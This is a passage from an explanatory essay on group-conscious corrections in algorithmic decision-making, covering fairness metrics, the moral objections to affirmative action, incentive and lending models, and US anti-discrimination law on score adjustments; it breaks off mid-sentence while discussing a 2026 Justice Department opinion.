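A group-conscious correction also treats two people with identical files differently, so these audits would flag it too. However, a designer can base the size of the correction on an estimate of the bias, while a language model's preference comes from its training, which was not adjusted for the amount of bias in a particular employer's applications.

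Suppose an employer finds that biased references lower Black candidates' chances of an interview by 2 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini, which favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points in Gao and colleagues' audit, would offset less than a third of this. Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured them by 3.01 points, would overcorrect. Switching from the first model to the second would make the "correction" about five times larger without anyone deciding that it should be. Rewriting the job advertisement could change it again. Disabled candidates, whom human employers already reject far more often than others, would get a further penalty.

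Equalising the overall rates afterwards does not make the preference a suitable correction either. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cutoff until half of its recommendations went to women. Most of the models still recommended women for jobs with advertised wages about 9% to 57% lower than those of the jobs they recommended men for.

An employer could instead remove the unplanned preference and then add its own correction. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in a model's internal calculations that tracked race and gender, and set the value along each one to the midpoint between the groups. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in all their tests, usually to less than 1, and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems don't have.

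### Choosing between open thresholds and group-blind models

The strongest practical argument for open thresholds is that people can debate them. If a university lowers its interview threshold for Black applicants by 0.05, anyone can ask what evidence supports that figure. A setting that controls how strongly a training program penalises unequal selection rates is much harder to debate, because people can't tell from it who will gain or lose. Lipton and colleagues add that, if there are enough places, a designer can lower the threshold for the disadvantaged group without raising it for anyone. No member of that group then loses a place because of the correction.

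Group-blind models still have an advantage where organisations cannot collect group data or use it for individual decisions. They also don't always work by rewarding irrelevant features. In the hiring simulation, past decisions depended only on experience, so a group-blind model could equalise the rates only by using something unrelated to the job. But for the bank with two postcodes, reweighing removed a false association, so the corrected model did not need to identify anyone's race.

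A designer can check which of the two has happened by comparing the decisions before and after the correction to see who gained, who lost and which features they had. Lipton and colleagues could count the women among the 43 new rejections because their records included gender. A university that runs the same check needs group data for at least a sample of its applicants, even if its model never uses that data.

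## Moral objections to group-conscious decisions, and the replies

Suppose a university adds 8 marks to every Black applicant's essay-test score, and a white applicant who scored 72 loses the last place to a Black applicant who scored 68 before the correction. The white applicant may think this unfair, and even people who would benefit from the correction may object. How well a defender can answer these objections depends largely on why the university added the marks.

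### The same record should get the same decision

The white applicant's simplest complaint combines three claims:

1. A university should treat equally qualified people alike, and should not prefer a less qualified person to a more qualified one.
2. The mark shows how qualified an applicant is.
3. The correction gives the place to the applicant with the lower mark.

Defenders of corrections can accept the principle but deny that the marks show who is better qualified. If markers take 8 marks off Black applicants' essays, a Black applicant whose essay was marked 68 should have received 76, and the university would break the principle by choosing the applicant with 72.

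Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turn the principle into a mathematical condition. They assume a *metric*, d, which gives the distance between any two people for the purpose of a particular decision. In the simplest version it runs from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are very different. If M(x) stands for person x's chances of each possible decision, a fair classifier satisfies

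D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people, where D measures how far apart their chances are. For a yes-or-no decision, two people at a distance of 0.1 can have chances of a "yes" that differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Requiring that similar people be treated alike still allows very different selection rates if two groups are far apart on the metric used to measure similarity. Requiring only equal rates doesn't protect individuals. A hostile employer could meet that requirement by deliberately hiring unqualified members of a minority, then cite their failure as a reason to stop hiring from that group. Dwork and colleagues therefore propose *fair affirmative action*, which equalises the rates between groups and still treats similar people alike within each group.

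Suppose half of the white applicants and a fifth of the Black applicants have strong files. The metric puts all strong files at distance 0 from each other and at distance 1 from weak ones. The procedure has two steps:

1. Match Black applicants with white applicants who are as similar as possible, spreading the matches evenly over all the white applicants. Black applicants with strong files match white applicants with strong files, but they cover only 20 of the 50 percentage points. The other 30 have to come from the 80% of Black applicants whose files are weak. Those files are all alike, so each gets the same 30/80 = 37.5% chance of a match with a strong file.
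2. Choose decisions for the white applicants, taking into account the effect on the Black applicants matched with them, and give each Black applicant the decision of their match.

If the university interviews every applicant with a strong file, 37.5% of Black applicants with weak files, and no white applicants with weak files, it interviews half of each group. No Black applicant with a strong file loses out to one with a weak file.

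White applicants with weak files can still object that they have no chance of an interview, while Black applicants with the same files have a 37.5% chance. Dwork and colleagues prove that the average breach of their condition between groups is at most the average distance between matched people, which is 0.3 here. They suggest that relaxing the condition makes sense when comparisons between groups are less reliable than comparisons within them.

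They also describe adjusting the metric so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. They reason that unequal access to resources leaves some people's potential undeveloped. Under the adjusted metric, the university treats similar people alike, so a critic has to argue that the metric is wrong.

Someone has to supply that metric, which Dwork and colleagues call one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that even with an agreed metric, a method that relies on samples can't guarantee the condition for every pair of people.

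Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real disagreement is about why groups differ. Suppose a college concludes that adversity costs one group 100 points on the SAT on average. It can then treat an applicant from that group with 1500 as similar to an applicant from another group with 1600. A college that attributes the gap to personal choices would compare the raw scores. For either explanation, Binns finds both an individual measure and a group measure that fit:

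| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare raw scores | Scores equally reliable in each group |
| Unjust structures | Compare scores adjusted for group | Equal selection rates |

Measures in the same row reflect the same view, so they need not conflict in principle, but they can still select different people. If a gap is 150 points and adversity explains 100, adjusting the scores for adversity leaves a 50-point gap, while equalising selection rates stops that remaining gap from affecting who gets in. Two people can also agree that bad schooling caused a gap but disagree about whether a university should select for present ability or for what applicants could have achieved. Under Binns's argument, they have to state this disagreement, but the argument does not resolve it.

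Another critic may say that the university should judge people as individuals, not by generalisations about their group. Binns replies that every classifier generalises. It rejects an applicant with low grades based only on that applicant's file and how earlier applicants with similar files fared. Someone who objects to all such generalisation should object to using machine learning for the decision at all.

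Some people accept generalisations from grades but think race should never count, whatever the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Affirmative Action* (2001) recounts Lisa Newton's 1973 argument that favouring Black people and women violates the equality of citizens just as earlier discrimination did. In reply, Ronald Dworkin distinguishes a right to equal treatment, such as one vote each, from a right to "treatment as an equal". The second right requires a university to take each applicant's loss seriously and never to act out of contempt for their group, but it allows other people's gains to outweigh the loss. Dworkin thinks segregation violated this right but a well-meant correction need not. Newton's supporters can answer that people have a right not to lose a place because of their race, whatever the motive, and evidence about bias in the marks can't settle that disagreement.

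### Group membership is a crude measure of disadvantage

The second objection is that even if Black applicants are disadvantaged on average, some grew up rich and went to excellent schools, while some white applicants grew up poor and went to bad ones. An equal bonus for every Black applicant gives the first kind of applicant an advantage they don't need and the second kind nothing. In the 1970s, Robert Simon, George Sher and Alan Goldman added that the people who gain from a preference tend to have good credentials already, so they are the group members least likely to have been harmed by past wrongs. The earlier example of uneven losses has this problem, since most of the extra places go to Black applicants who had lost no marks.

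The objection is weaker when the bias is based on race. A marker who deducts marks because a pupil's name suggests their race does so whether the pupil's parents are surgeons or cleaners, so correcting for parental income would miss the error. The objection is stronger when a correction is meant to make up for poor schools or a lack of coaching, because universities can often find out about these directly.

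To compare the options, suppose 20% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants are poor. Every poor applicant loses 10 marks, and every Black applicant loses 5 for reasons unrelated to money. So white applicants lose 2 marks on average and Black applicants lose 10, a gap of 8. The table shows how far each kind of applicant ends up above or below the score they would have had without these losses.

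| Applicant | No correction | 8 marks for Black applicants | 10 marks for poor applicants | 10 for poor and 5 for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, not poor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White, poor | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Black, not poor | −5 | +3 | −5 | 0 |
| Black, poor | −15 | −7 | −5 | 0 |
| Average gap between races | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The class-based correction closes only 3 marks of the 8-mark gap between the races. But if 80% of applicants are white, it leaves people 1 mark away from the right result on average, compared with 2.6 for the race-based correction. The better choice therefore depends on whether the university wants to remove the racial gap or to judge each person accurately. Using both race and class achieves both goals. Class can replace race completely only if the 5 marks of the gap that are unrelated to money fall to zero.

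Because white applicants outnumber Black applicants, most recipients of a class-based bonus are not Black, even though Black applicants are far more likely to be poor. In a pool of 1,000 applicants with these proportions, 160 of the 260 poor applicants are white.

A ban on racial preferences need not reduce a school's share of Black students. When the University of Michigan Law School still used such preferences, Black students made up roughly 6 to 7% of each entering class, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Michigan voters banned the preferences in 2006, and the class of 2026 is 9% Black. However, these figures don't show that considering applicants' social class caused the increase. The applicant pool may have changed over two decades, and the school may have changed how it counts students, since the published shares for the class of 2026 add up to 102%. One highly selective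 law school is also weak evidence about other universities.

If a university chooses a measure of class because that measure raises the number of Black students, it should examine the choice as it would any hidden correction. A bonus for growing up in certain postcodes might reflect real hardship, or it might just stand in for race, as hair length stood in for sex in the hiring simulation.

### The cost falls on people who did no wrong

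The white applicant with a score of 72 did not mark the essays or decide how to fund the schools. He would have had the place without the correction. If it is wrong to make innocent people bear the burden of what others did, the university seems to have wronged him.

Whether it did depends on what the 8 marks are for. Suppose they restore marks that the markers took off because of his rival's race. An accurate test would have given the rival 76 and him 72, so without the correction he would have had the place only because of the markers' mistake. Correcting it takes nothing from him that an accurate process would have given him. The transplant network's backdated waiting times work the same way, because other patients move down the list only to roughly where they would have been if the kidney formula had never included race.

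This reply works for the rejected applicant only if the rival really lost 8 marks to biased marking. If the markers treated this rival fairly, the essay was worth 68, and the correction denies the applicant a place he should have had. A correction based on an average will include some cases like this. The university can defend the correction if it makes fewer mistakes than the uncorrected test, but it can't tell every rejected applicant that he has lost nothing.

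Now suppose the markers were fair and the rival wrote a weaker essay because of worse schooling. An accurate test would give the place to the white applicant, so the correction does impose a loss on him. The correction then needs a justification other than accuracy, and philosophers have proposed several.

Judith Jarvis Thomson defended hiring preferences in 1973 as redress for the past exclusion of women and minorities. Simon, Sher and Goldman objected that such preferences burden young white men, the people least likely to be responsible for that exclusion. Mary Anne Warren replied, in the case of women, that the men who lose jobs to a preference have probably benefited from sexism at other times or will later, and that the women who get the jobs have probably suffered from it. James Rachels argued that some white applicants are better qualified only because they did not face the obstacles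 their Black competitors did, so when they lose out to a preference, they lose an advantage they had by luck.

Rachels conceded that preferences could be unjust to some white applicants, but thought that having none would be unjust to Black applicants. Sher answered that if preferences are meant to cancel unfair advantages, they should vary with people's backgrounds rather than give everyone in a group the same bonus. A classifier that can use detailed personal histories could partly meet this demand.

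Thomas Nagel, also writing in 1973, defended preferences without relying on compensation. He argued that they can serve a social good without injustice, because the practice of tying economic rewards to credentials is itself indefensible. On this view, the white applicant's score of 72 never gave him a strong moral claim to the rewards that come with the place. It is hard to accept this argument for corrections alone, since it also weakens the complaint of a Black applicant who loses a place despite better credentials.

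Goldman defended a rule of hiring the most competent person, but based it partly on a right to equal opportunity. He concluded that where opportunities are unequal, short-run departures from the rule can be just if they make opportunities more equal later. Some philosophers read John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity more strictly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Affirmative Action*, Robert Taylor argues that it rules out racial preferences meant to overcome past oppression. But Rawls designed his principles for the basic structure of a well-ordered society, and applying them to a society with a history of such oppression requires further argument.

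Elizabeth Anderson instead makes a forward-looking argument that a democracy needs racially integrated institutions, because an elite drawn from isolated parts of society will not know how other people live or what concerns them. This argument does not depend on any particular applicant having suffered, so it avoids the complaint that preferences help the wrong victims.

These justifications would lead a designer to different corrections. Thomson's requires an estimate of past harm and, if Sher is right, a separate estimate for each person. Anderson's requires a judgement about how many Black students the university needs, and the designer could then set a group-specific threshold without estimating bias in the marks. If a university defends its correction as repairing a measurement error but sets the size of the correction to meet a representation target, the reason it gives a rejected applicant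 will not explain why he lost the place.

### Lower standards can weaken the incentive to learn

A correction may also harm the people it is meant to help. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) construct a model in which this happens even though two groups start with the same abilities. In the model, people acquire a skill only if they benefit from having it. A rule requiring equal outcomes can lead employers to promote people who lack the skill, which reduces the benefit of acquiring it.

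In a numerical example that fits their model, a good job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and the cost of acquiring the skill it requires is spread evenly across workers from 0 to 1. A test then gives each worker a pass, a fail or an unclear result. Of the workers with the skill, 70% pass and 30% get an unclear result. Of those without it, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. An employer gains 2 by promoting a skilled worker and loses 3 by promoting an unskilled one. Promoting workers with unclear results is therefore worthwhile only if at least half of their group has the skill.

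- If workers expect employers to promote people with unclear results, acquiring the skill raises their chance of promotion from 20% to 100%. This is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so 56% of them acquire it.
- If they expect employers to reject people with unclear results, the skill raises their chance from 0 to 70%. This is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 49% acquire it.

Whether employers trust a group or distrust it, their expectation confirms itself. They can end up trusting the majority, 56% of whom have the skill, and distrusting an otherwise identical minority, 49% of whom have it. No single employer can change this, because workers decide whether to learn the skill before they know which employer they will meet.

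Suppose the government now requires equal promotion rates, and the minority makes up 5% of workers. Employers promote 64.8% of the majority, consisting of the 56% who have the skill and a fifth of the rest. If they also promoted minority workers with unclear test results, but not those who failed, 56% of the minority would acquire the skill and the rates would match. But employers believe that only 49% of the minority have the skill, so they expect to promote only 59.2% of the minority this way. To reach 64.8%, they also promote some minority workers who failed the test. Rejecting some majority workers instead would cost employers more because the majority is so much larger.

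Minority workers now have a chance of promotion even if they fail, so fewer of them acquire the skill. Employers then have to promote still more of those who fail. The process settles when employers promote 21% of those who fail and only 44% of minority workers have the skill. Promotion rates are equal, but employers believe, correctly, that even fewer minority workers have the skill than before the rule. Coate and Loury call this a *patronizing equilibrium*. If the government lifted the rule, employers would again reject minority workers with unclear results.

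The model also shows when equal promotion rates help. Workers have little reason to learn a skill if the standard is so high that almost nobody gets promoted, or so low that almost everybody does. Lowering the standard therefore strengthens the incentive if the standard was very high, but weakens it if the standard was already lenient. As a rough rule, Coate and Loury find that equal promotion rates will eliminate the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has the skill, or if the skill isn't worth learning for the average worker even with the best possible incentives. Employers then come to believe the same things about both groups, and the government can lift the rule without changing how employers behave.

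A correction that restores only the marks taken by bias does not weaken the incentive to study. If markers take 8 marks off Black applicants' essays and the university adds 8 back, an hour of study is worth as much to them as to anyone else. Targets that force a decision-maker to go further can weaken that incentive. Coate and Loury's simplest remedy is to require employers to treat workers with equal test results equally, but they set it aside because a regulator can't see everything an employer relies on. An auditor with access to a classifier's inputs and scores is better placed to enforce such a rule, though the rule would not help if the test results were themselves biased.

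Laboratory evidence is more encouraging, at least while a policy lasts. Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, set up small markets in which firms came to discriminate against one group of workers, then paid the firms subsidies for hiring from that group. The subsidies varied in size and duration but had nearly the same effect, practically eliminating the discrimination. The result does not rule out a patronizing equilibrium under a rule requiring equal rates, because such a rule may not leave a firm free to turn down a worker it thinks unqualified, as a subsidy does.

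Loury has also written that racial preferences can be poorly targeted and can damage the incentives and reputations of the people they favour, but he concludes that some form of affirmative action is still necessary. He proposes "developmental affirmative action", which directs help by race but focuses on improving people's skills before they compete.

### Loans that borrowers can't repay

In lending, a favourable decision can harm the person who gets it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model what happens to borrowers' credit scores after the bank has decided. In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and a borrower who defaults loses 150. For a borrower with a chance ρ of repaying, the expected change is

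75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan makes a profit only if ρ is above 80%. Borrowers between the two figures would benefit from loans that the bank doesn't want to make, so a correction that gets them loans helps them. A correction that also extends loans to people below two-thirds lowers their scores on average.

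Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 people. Of these, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 30 have a 75% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the safest people first.

| Share of the group who get a loan | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's choice) | +10.5 |
| 50% | +16.1 |
| 60% | +10.1 |
| 70% | +4.1 |
| 80% | −1.9 |

The group does best when the bank lends to 50% of its members. At 60%, its average score rises slightly less than it would have without the correction, which Liu and colleagues call *relative harm*. At 80%, the average falls, which they call *active harm*. If the bank lends to 80% of a much larger group and demographic parity requires it to equalise the rates, it will mostly lend more to the smaller group, because cutting loans to the larger one would reduce its profit more. Demographic parity is therefore most dangerous for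 a small group whose members are much less likely to repay.

Liu and colleagues tested the model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but profit maximisation and Hardt and colleagues' equal-opportunity condition did not. When a default cost ten times as much, the bank lent so cautiously that none of the three policies caused active harm. Liu and colleagues also show that in some populations equal opportunity harms the disadvantaged group while demographic parity helps it, and that equal opportunity can lead a bank to lend less to the group than it would without a correction.

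This assumes that the bank knows people's real chances of repaying. Suppose the records are biased, and the 50 people who appear to have a 40% chance really have a 70% chance. Each loan to them then raises their score by 7.5 points on average, and lending to 80% of the group produces a gain of 18.4 points instead of a loss of 1.9. The bias that gives a designer a reason to correct the decisions therefore also makes the correction less likely to harm anyone. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that corrections help in more situations when a bank underestimates a group.

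The model covers only one round and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates many rounds with nearly the same data but different assumptions about how people respond. In the simulation, demographic parity harmed the advantaged group at first but eventually left both groups better off than the advantaged group had been at the start. The two results are compatible, since a policy can do harm in its first years and good later. But they give a lender little guidance without evidence about how real borrowers respond. Liu and colleagues also warn that over long periods, changes in the wider economy may matter more than lending policy.

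If a lender can predict the effects of its loans, it can choose its lending policy based on those effects. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the example, the bank would lend to 50% of the group if the limit allowed it, without needing to compare that rate with any other group's.

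### When a correction should stop

A correction for biased measurement should shrink as the bias does. The university can measure the bias by having markers grade one sample of essays with names visible and another with names hidden. If the penalty for Black applicants has fallen from 8 marks to 3, keeping the 8-mark offset would give them an unearned advantage of 5 marks. If the university hides the names on all the essays and nothing else reveals the writer's race, the offset for that bias should end at once. A fixed end date is less reliable than these checks, because the bias may disappear earlier or last longer.

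Corrections with other purposes need other tests for when they should end. Goldman's argument supports preferences only until opportunities are more equal, and Anderson's supports them only while the integration of institutions depends on them. Redress of the kind Thomson defended should end when the people harmed have received it, but applying this test requires deciding whether their children also count as harmed.

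Equal selection rates do not show that a correction has worked. In the patronizing equilibrium, employers promote 64.8% of each group, but 86% of the promoted majority workers have the skill and only 68% of the promoted minority workers do. An organisation should therefore compare how well the people it selects from each group perform later. It can also reduce the correction in small steps and see whether the gap in selection rates returns.

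Either check can go wrong if the university retrains its classifier on decisions it made under the correction. The new model will learn the 8 extra marks as part of the committee's habits, and a designer who then adds another 8 will correct for the same bias twice. To avoid this, the university has to keep a record of the original marks and every adjustment.

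## Whether the law allows group-conscious corrections

The US government once openly adjusted test scores by race on a national scale, and Congress later banned the practice. In the 1980s, public employment services used the General Aptitude Test Battery, 12 subtests of reasoning, perception and manual dexterity, to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. The Department of Labor had a statistical analysis suggesting that the battery could help select workers for all 12,000 jobs in the American economy. It also realised that ranking people by raw score would produce racial gaps that were probably illegal, so it converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's racial group. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) gives the example of a raw score of 300, which might put a white applicant at the 45th percentile and a Black applicant at the 83rd.

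Using these percentiles amounts to setting group-specific thresholds. If an employer wanted everyone above the 70th percentile, the Black applicant with 300 would get a referral and the white applicant with 300 would not. One can defend this without claiming the test was biased. In 1989, a National Research Council committee recommended that the services keep adjusting scores because the test predicted job performance only modestly and its errors fell more heavily on able minority workers.

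Critics called the practice "race-norming", and it became one of the main issues in the negotiations over the Civil Rights Act of 1991. That act added section 703(l) to existing law, which bars employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The wording covers both equivalent procedures described earlier, adding 8 points to a group's scores and lowering its cutoff by 8.

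The ban applies even if an adjustment would make the test more accurate. Bent imagines a city that promotes firefighters using a written test and a field test, and finds that the written test predicts success only for white candidates and the field test only for the others. Giving the written test a weight of 75% for white candidates and 25% for everyone else would improve the predictions but be illegal. Courts have been more tolerant of physical tests. In 2016, a federal appeals court accepted a requirement of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women because it considered the two standards equally demanding. That reasoning depends on physiological differences between the sexes, so it doesn't help an employer who wants to adjust scores by race.

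### Whether a hiring model is a test

Bent argues that the ban does not cover a model that predicts performance from an applicant's file. Congress did not define "employment related tests", but elsewhere in the 1991 act it used the broader term "employment practice". The Americans with Disabilities Act likewise distinguishes employment tests from "other selection criteria". Congress debated ability tests such as the General Aptitude Test Battery, and an early draft of the ban mentioned only "ability tests".

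Bent concludes that an employer with a valid affirmative-action plan could interview white applicants with a grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75, because a grade average is not a test. By the same reasoning, the employer could set different cutoffs for a model's scores.

*Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang 2020) instead treats group-specific thresholds in hiring as the kind of adjustment that Congress outlawed. Bent's reading seems most plausible for a model that uses only CVs. If the model also uses an online reasoning test, a group term that adds back the points one group loses on that test comes very close to altering the test's result. A judge might also ask why Congress would forbid an employer to lower a cutoff on a simple test but allow the employer to lower one on a more complicated score.

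### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Outside section 703(l), a correction has to satisfy two general rules. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, forbids *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Even a well-meant correction can break this rule, because disparate treatment doesn't require hostility. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group don't need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring such a claim.

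Title VII also forbids *disparate impact*, where a neutral practice burdens one group without enough justification. Suppose an employer's group-blind model recommends 30% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. A lawsuit would have three steps:

1. The rejected applicants must show that a particular practice, here the model, causes the gap.
2. The employer must then show that the model is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
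3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

Label bias can make the second step too easy for the employer. A model trained on the ratings of prejudiced supervisors will predict those ratings well, and the employer can present that accuracy as proof that the model is related to the job. At the third step, the applicants can propose a reweighed model as the alternative if reweighing narrows the gap without making the predictions worse.

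An employer that leaves the gap alone risks a disparate-impact claim from Black applicants, but closing it with a group-conscious correction risks a disparate-treatment claim from white applicants.

Public bodies must also respect the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to use race no more than necessary. Universities that accept federal money, including private ones, face the same standard under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The test for classifications by sex is easier to pass. As Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out, a government can therefore correct for discrimination against women more easily than for discrimination against Black people.

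### What Ricci means for a score offset

In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court considered a conflict between the two rules. New Haven had given its firefighters a promotion exam. White candidates did better than the others, and the city would have promoted no Black firefighters if it had used the results. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, and firefighters who had expected to be promoted sued for disparate treatment.

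The Court ruled for the firefighters. It held that an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and New Haven lacked one. Besides the gap in results, the city needed evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused a better alternative. The Court added that since an employer may not rescore a test by race, it certainly may not discard the whole test to get a different racial balance.

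An employer that scores its applicants, sees a gap and then adds 8 points to one group's scores is in a weaker legal position than New Haven, because it changes individuals' scores based on their race. But the Court left employers more room to act before they give a test. While designing its exam, New Haven could have given the oral part more weight for everyone if it had found that doing so would be equally valid and less likely to disadvantage Black candidates.

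For a classifier, this suggests correcting the model before it scores any real applicants and applying the same formula to all of them. But what *Ricci* allows may not include formulas that use race. Bent thinks the decision alone does not justify them.

### What the Harvard decision means for a score offset

A fixed offset in university admissions was unlawful well before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected the University of Michigan's practice of giving applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, it allowed the university's law school to consider race flexibly when reviewing each applicant. In the Harvard decision, the Court struck down similarly flexible programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

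The Court found the universities' goals too vague to measure and racial categories such as "Asian" too broad. It also objected that the programmes had no clear end point and that, because the number of places is fixed, favouring some applicants disadvantages others. American universities therefore can't legally justify a correction with Elizabeth Anderson's argument that a democracy needs racially integrated institutions, even if the argument is morally sound.

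Under the decision, applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and a university may give them credit for qualities they showed, such as courage or determination. The university must judge each person's experience, so a group term that adds the same amount to every Black applicant's score doesn't qualify. Race-based action may also be lawful if it remedies specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute.

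Suppose a university finds that its own markers take 4 marks off essays with names they associate with Black pupils. That is illegal discrimination of a known size, and a correction can end when the markers stop taking off the marks. But a court would ask whether the university could solve the problem without using race. The university could do that by having the essays marked again with the names hidden.

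The university cannot undo the effects of badly funded schools so easily, but it lacks a sufficient legal reason to offset them. In *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), the Court held that discrimination in society at large does not justify racial preferences. The law is therefore most open to an offset when the university could easily correct the problem without one.

### Three ways to defend a correction

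Bent's defence relies on two older Supreme Court decisions that let employers adopt voluntary affirmative-action plans. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), a plan reserved half of the places in a training programme for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local labour force. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a public agency aimed to hire three women for 55 expected openings. The decisions set three conditions:

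- There must be a "manifest imbalance" in jobs that were traditionally segregated.
- The plan must not unnecessarily harm other workers, for example by getting them fired or barring them from promotion altogether.
- If the plan reserves a specific number of places, it must be temporary.

A technology company that hires few women could probably meet the first condition. Bent would extend the condition to cover employers who have a balanced workforce but find that an uncorrected model would produce a large gap. On this view, evidence of the gap would be enough, even if the employer might have been able to defend the model in court.

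*Ricci* requires more evidence than this, so Bent relies on a distinction drawn by another federal appeals court. That court applied *Ricci* to employers that change the outcome of a procedure they have already used, and *Weber* and *Johnson* to employers that design a procedure for future use. A correction built into a model before its first use belongs in the second category.

Bent considers a strict requirement of equal selection rates the most legally vulnerable correction for public employers, because a court could treat it as a quota. Bent thinks counterfactual fairness, which earlier sections called the affirmative-action standard, might count as race-neutral because it applies the same way whichever race one switches. This is hard to accept for the essay test, where cancelling the whole indirect effect meant adding 4 points to every Black applicant's score, which looks much like the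 20 points in *Gratz*.

Ho and Xiang expect courts to treat most corrections as affirmative action. They reject the defence that race is only one of many features in a model, because Michigan's points system also considered grades, test scores and much else. They don't think using race only in training solves the problem either. They give the example of minority students who take fewer optional computer science courses because they feel unwelcome. The number of courses is then a poor measure of these students' ability, but a group-blind model can't account for this. Such a model may therefore be less accurate and less fair than one that uses race, which makes it hard to defend as the least restrictive option.

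They look instead to cases about government contracts, such as *Croson*. These cases allow a public body to use race explicitly, even in a numerical formula, if it has a strong basis in evidence for its own part in past discrimination and limits the remedy accordingly. In the essay-test example, a public university that employed the markers could take responsibility for the 2 marks that Black applicants lose on average because of names, but not for the other 6. This approach gives the university a reason to investigate its own bias, but it requires the kind of causal estimate that is difficult to make, as earlier sections explain. The backdated waiting times for Black kidney patients come closest to this model, because the size of the harm follows from a published multiplier. But this justification would still require proof that using the old formula was unlawful.

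In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim criticises Bent, Ho and Xiang for asking what could justify a correction, because asking this presupposes that the correction discriminates against white people. Organisations often take race into account without discriminating in the legal sense, for example when they collect demographic data or recruit more widely. Kim would say the same of many repairs to a model, such as filling gaps in the training data or choosing a better outcome to predict.

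Part of the argument is that no single model is correct. Designers make many choices, and several equally accurate models can reach different decisions about the same person. An applicant whom one model would have accepted therefore has no right to be judged by that model. This argument is strongest if the designer corrects the model before anyone uses it. If an organisation has already run the uncorrected version on real applicants, it can identify the people who lost a place because of the correction, as Lipton and colleagues did with the 43 new rejections in their test. The position of those people seems closer to that of the firefighters in New Haven.

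The table applies the reasoning of each position to three corrections in hiring.

| Correction | Bent | Ho and Xiang | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing records to undo prejudiced labels | Lawful under a valid plan | Less risky because the model looks neutral, but safest if the weights reflect the employer's own past bias | Probably not discrimination, so no defence needed |
| Training a group-blind model to equalise selection rates | Lawful under a valid plan, but a public employer's strict target may count as a quota | Looks neutral, but may be hard to justify if a model that uses race would do better | Depends on whether it removes a bias or rewards irrelevant features that reveal race |
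| Group-specific thresholds | Lawful under a valid plan, if the model is not a test | Needs documented past discrimination, and unlawful for aptitude tests | Hard to defend, because individuals face different standards |

The positions disagree least about reweighing. A university or employer that has evidence of prejudice in its old decisions can describe reweighing as repairing bad data, and the finished model gives any two applicants with the same file the same decision. That description doesn't fit the hiring model that favored long hair. It also gave applicants with the same file the same decision, but its designers had pushed it to use substitutes for sex.

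Bent also suggests that public employers could openly use a proxy for race. A designer could keep race out of the model but require that its predictions stay nearly the same if an applicant's address changes from a poor, mostly minority neighbourhood to a wealthy, mostly white one. The legal analogy is Texas's practice of admitting the top 10% of every high school's graduates to its state universities. The state adopted the practice to increase diversity, but the rule does not mention race. Ho and Xiang agree that using proxies carries less legal risk, though they warn that it encourages people to game the system.

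### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible and to give its enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money.

A larger change in the government's position followed on June 9, 2026, when the Justice Department's legal advisers published an opinion on Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the law, are unconstitutional. The guidelines allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. According to the opinion, this pushes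 employers to make decisions by race in order to avoid lawsuits. It would limit disparate impact to cases that suggest intentional discrimination, and it changes each step of a lawsuit:

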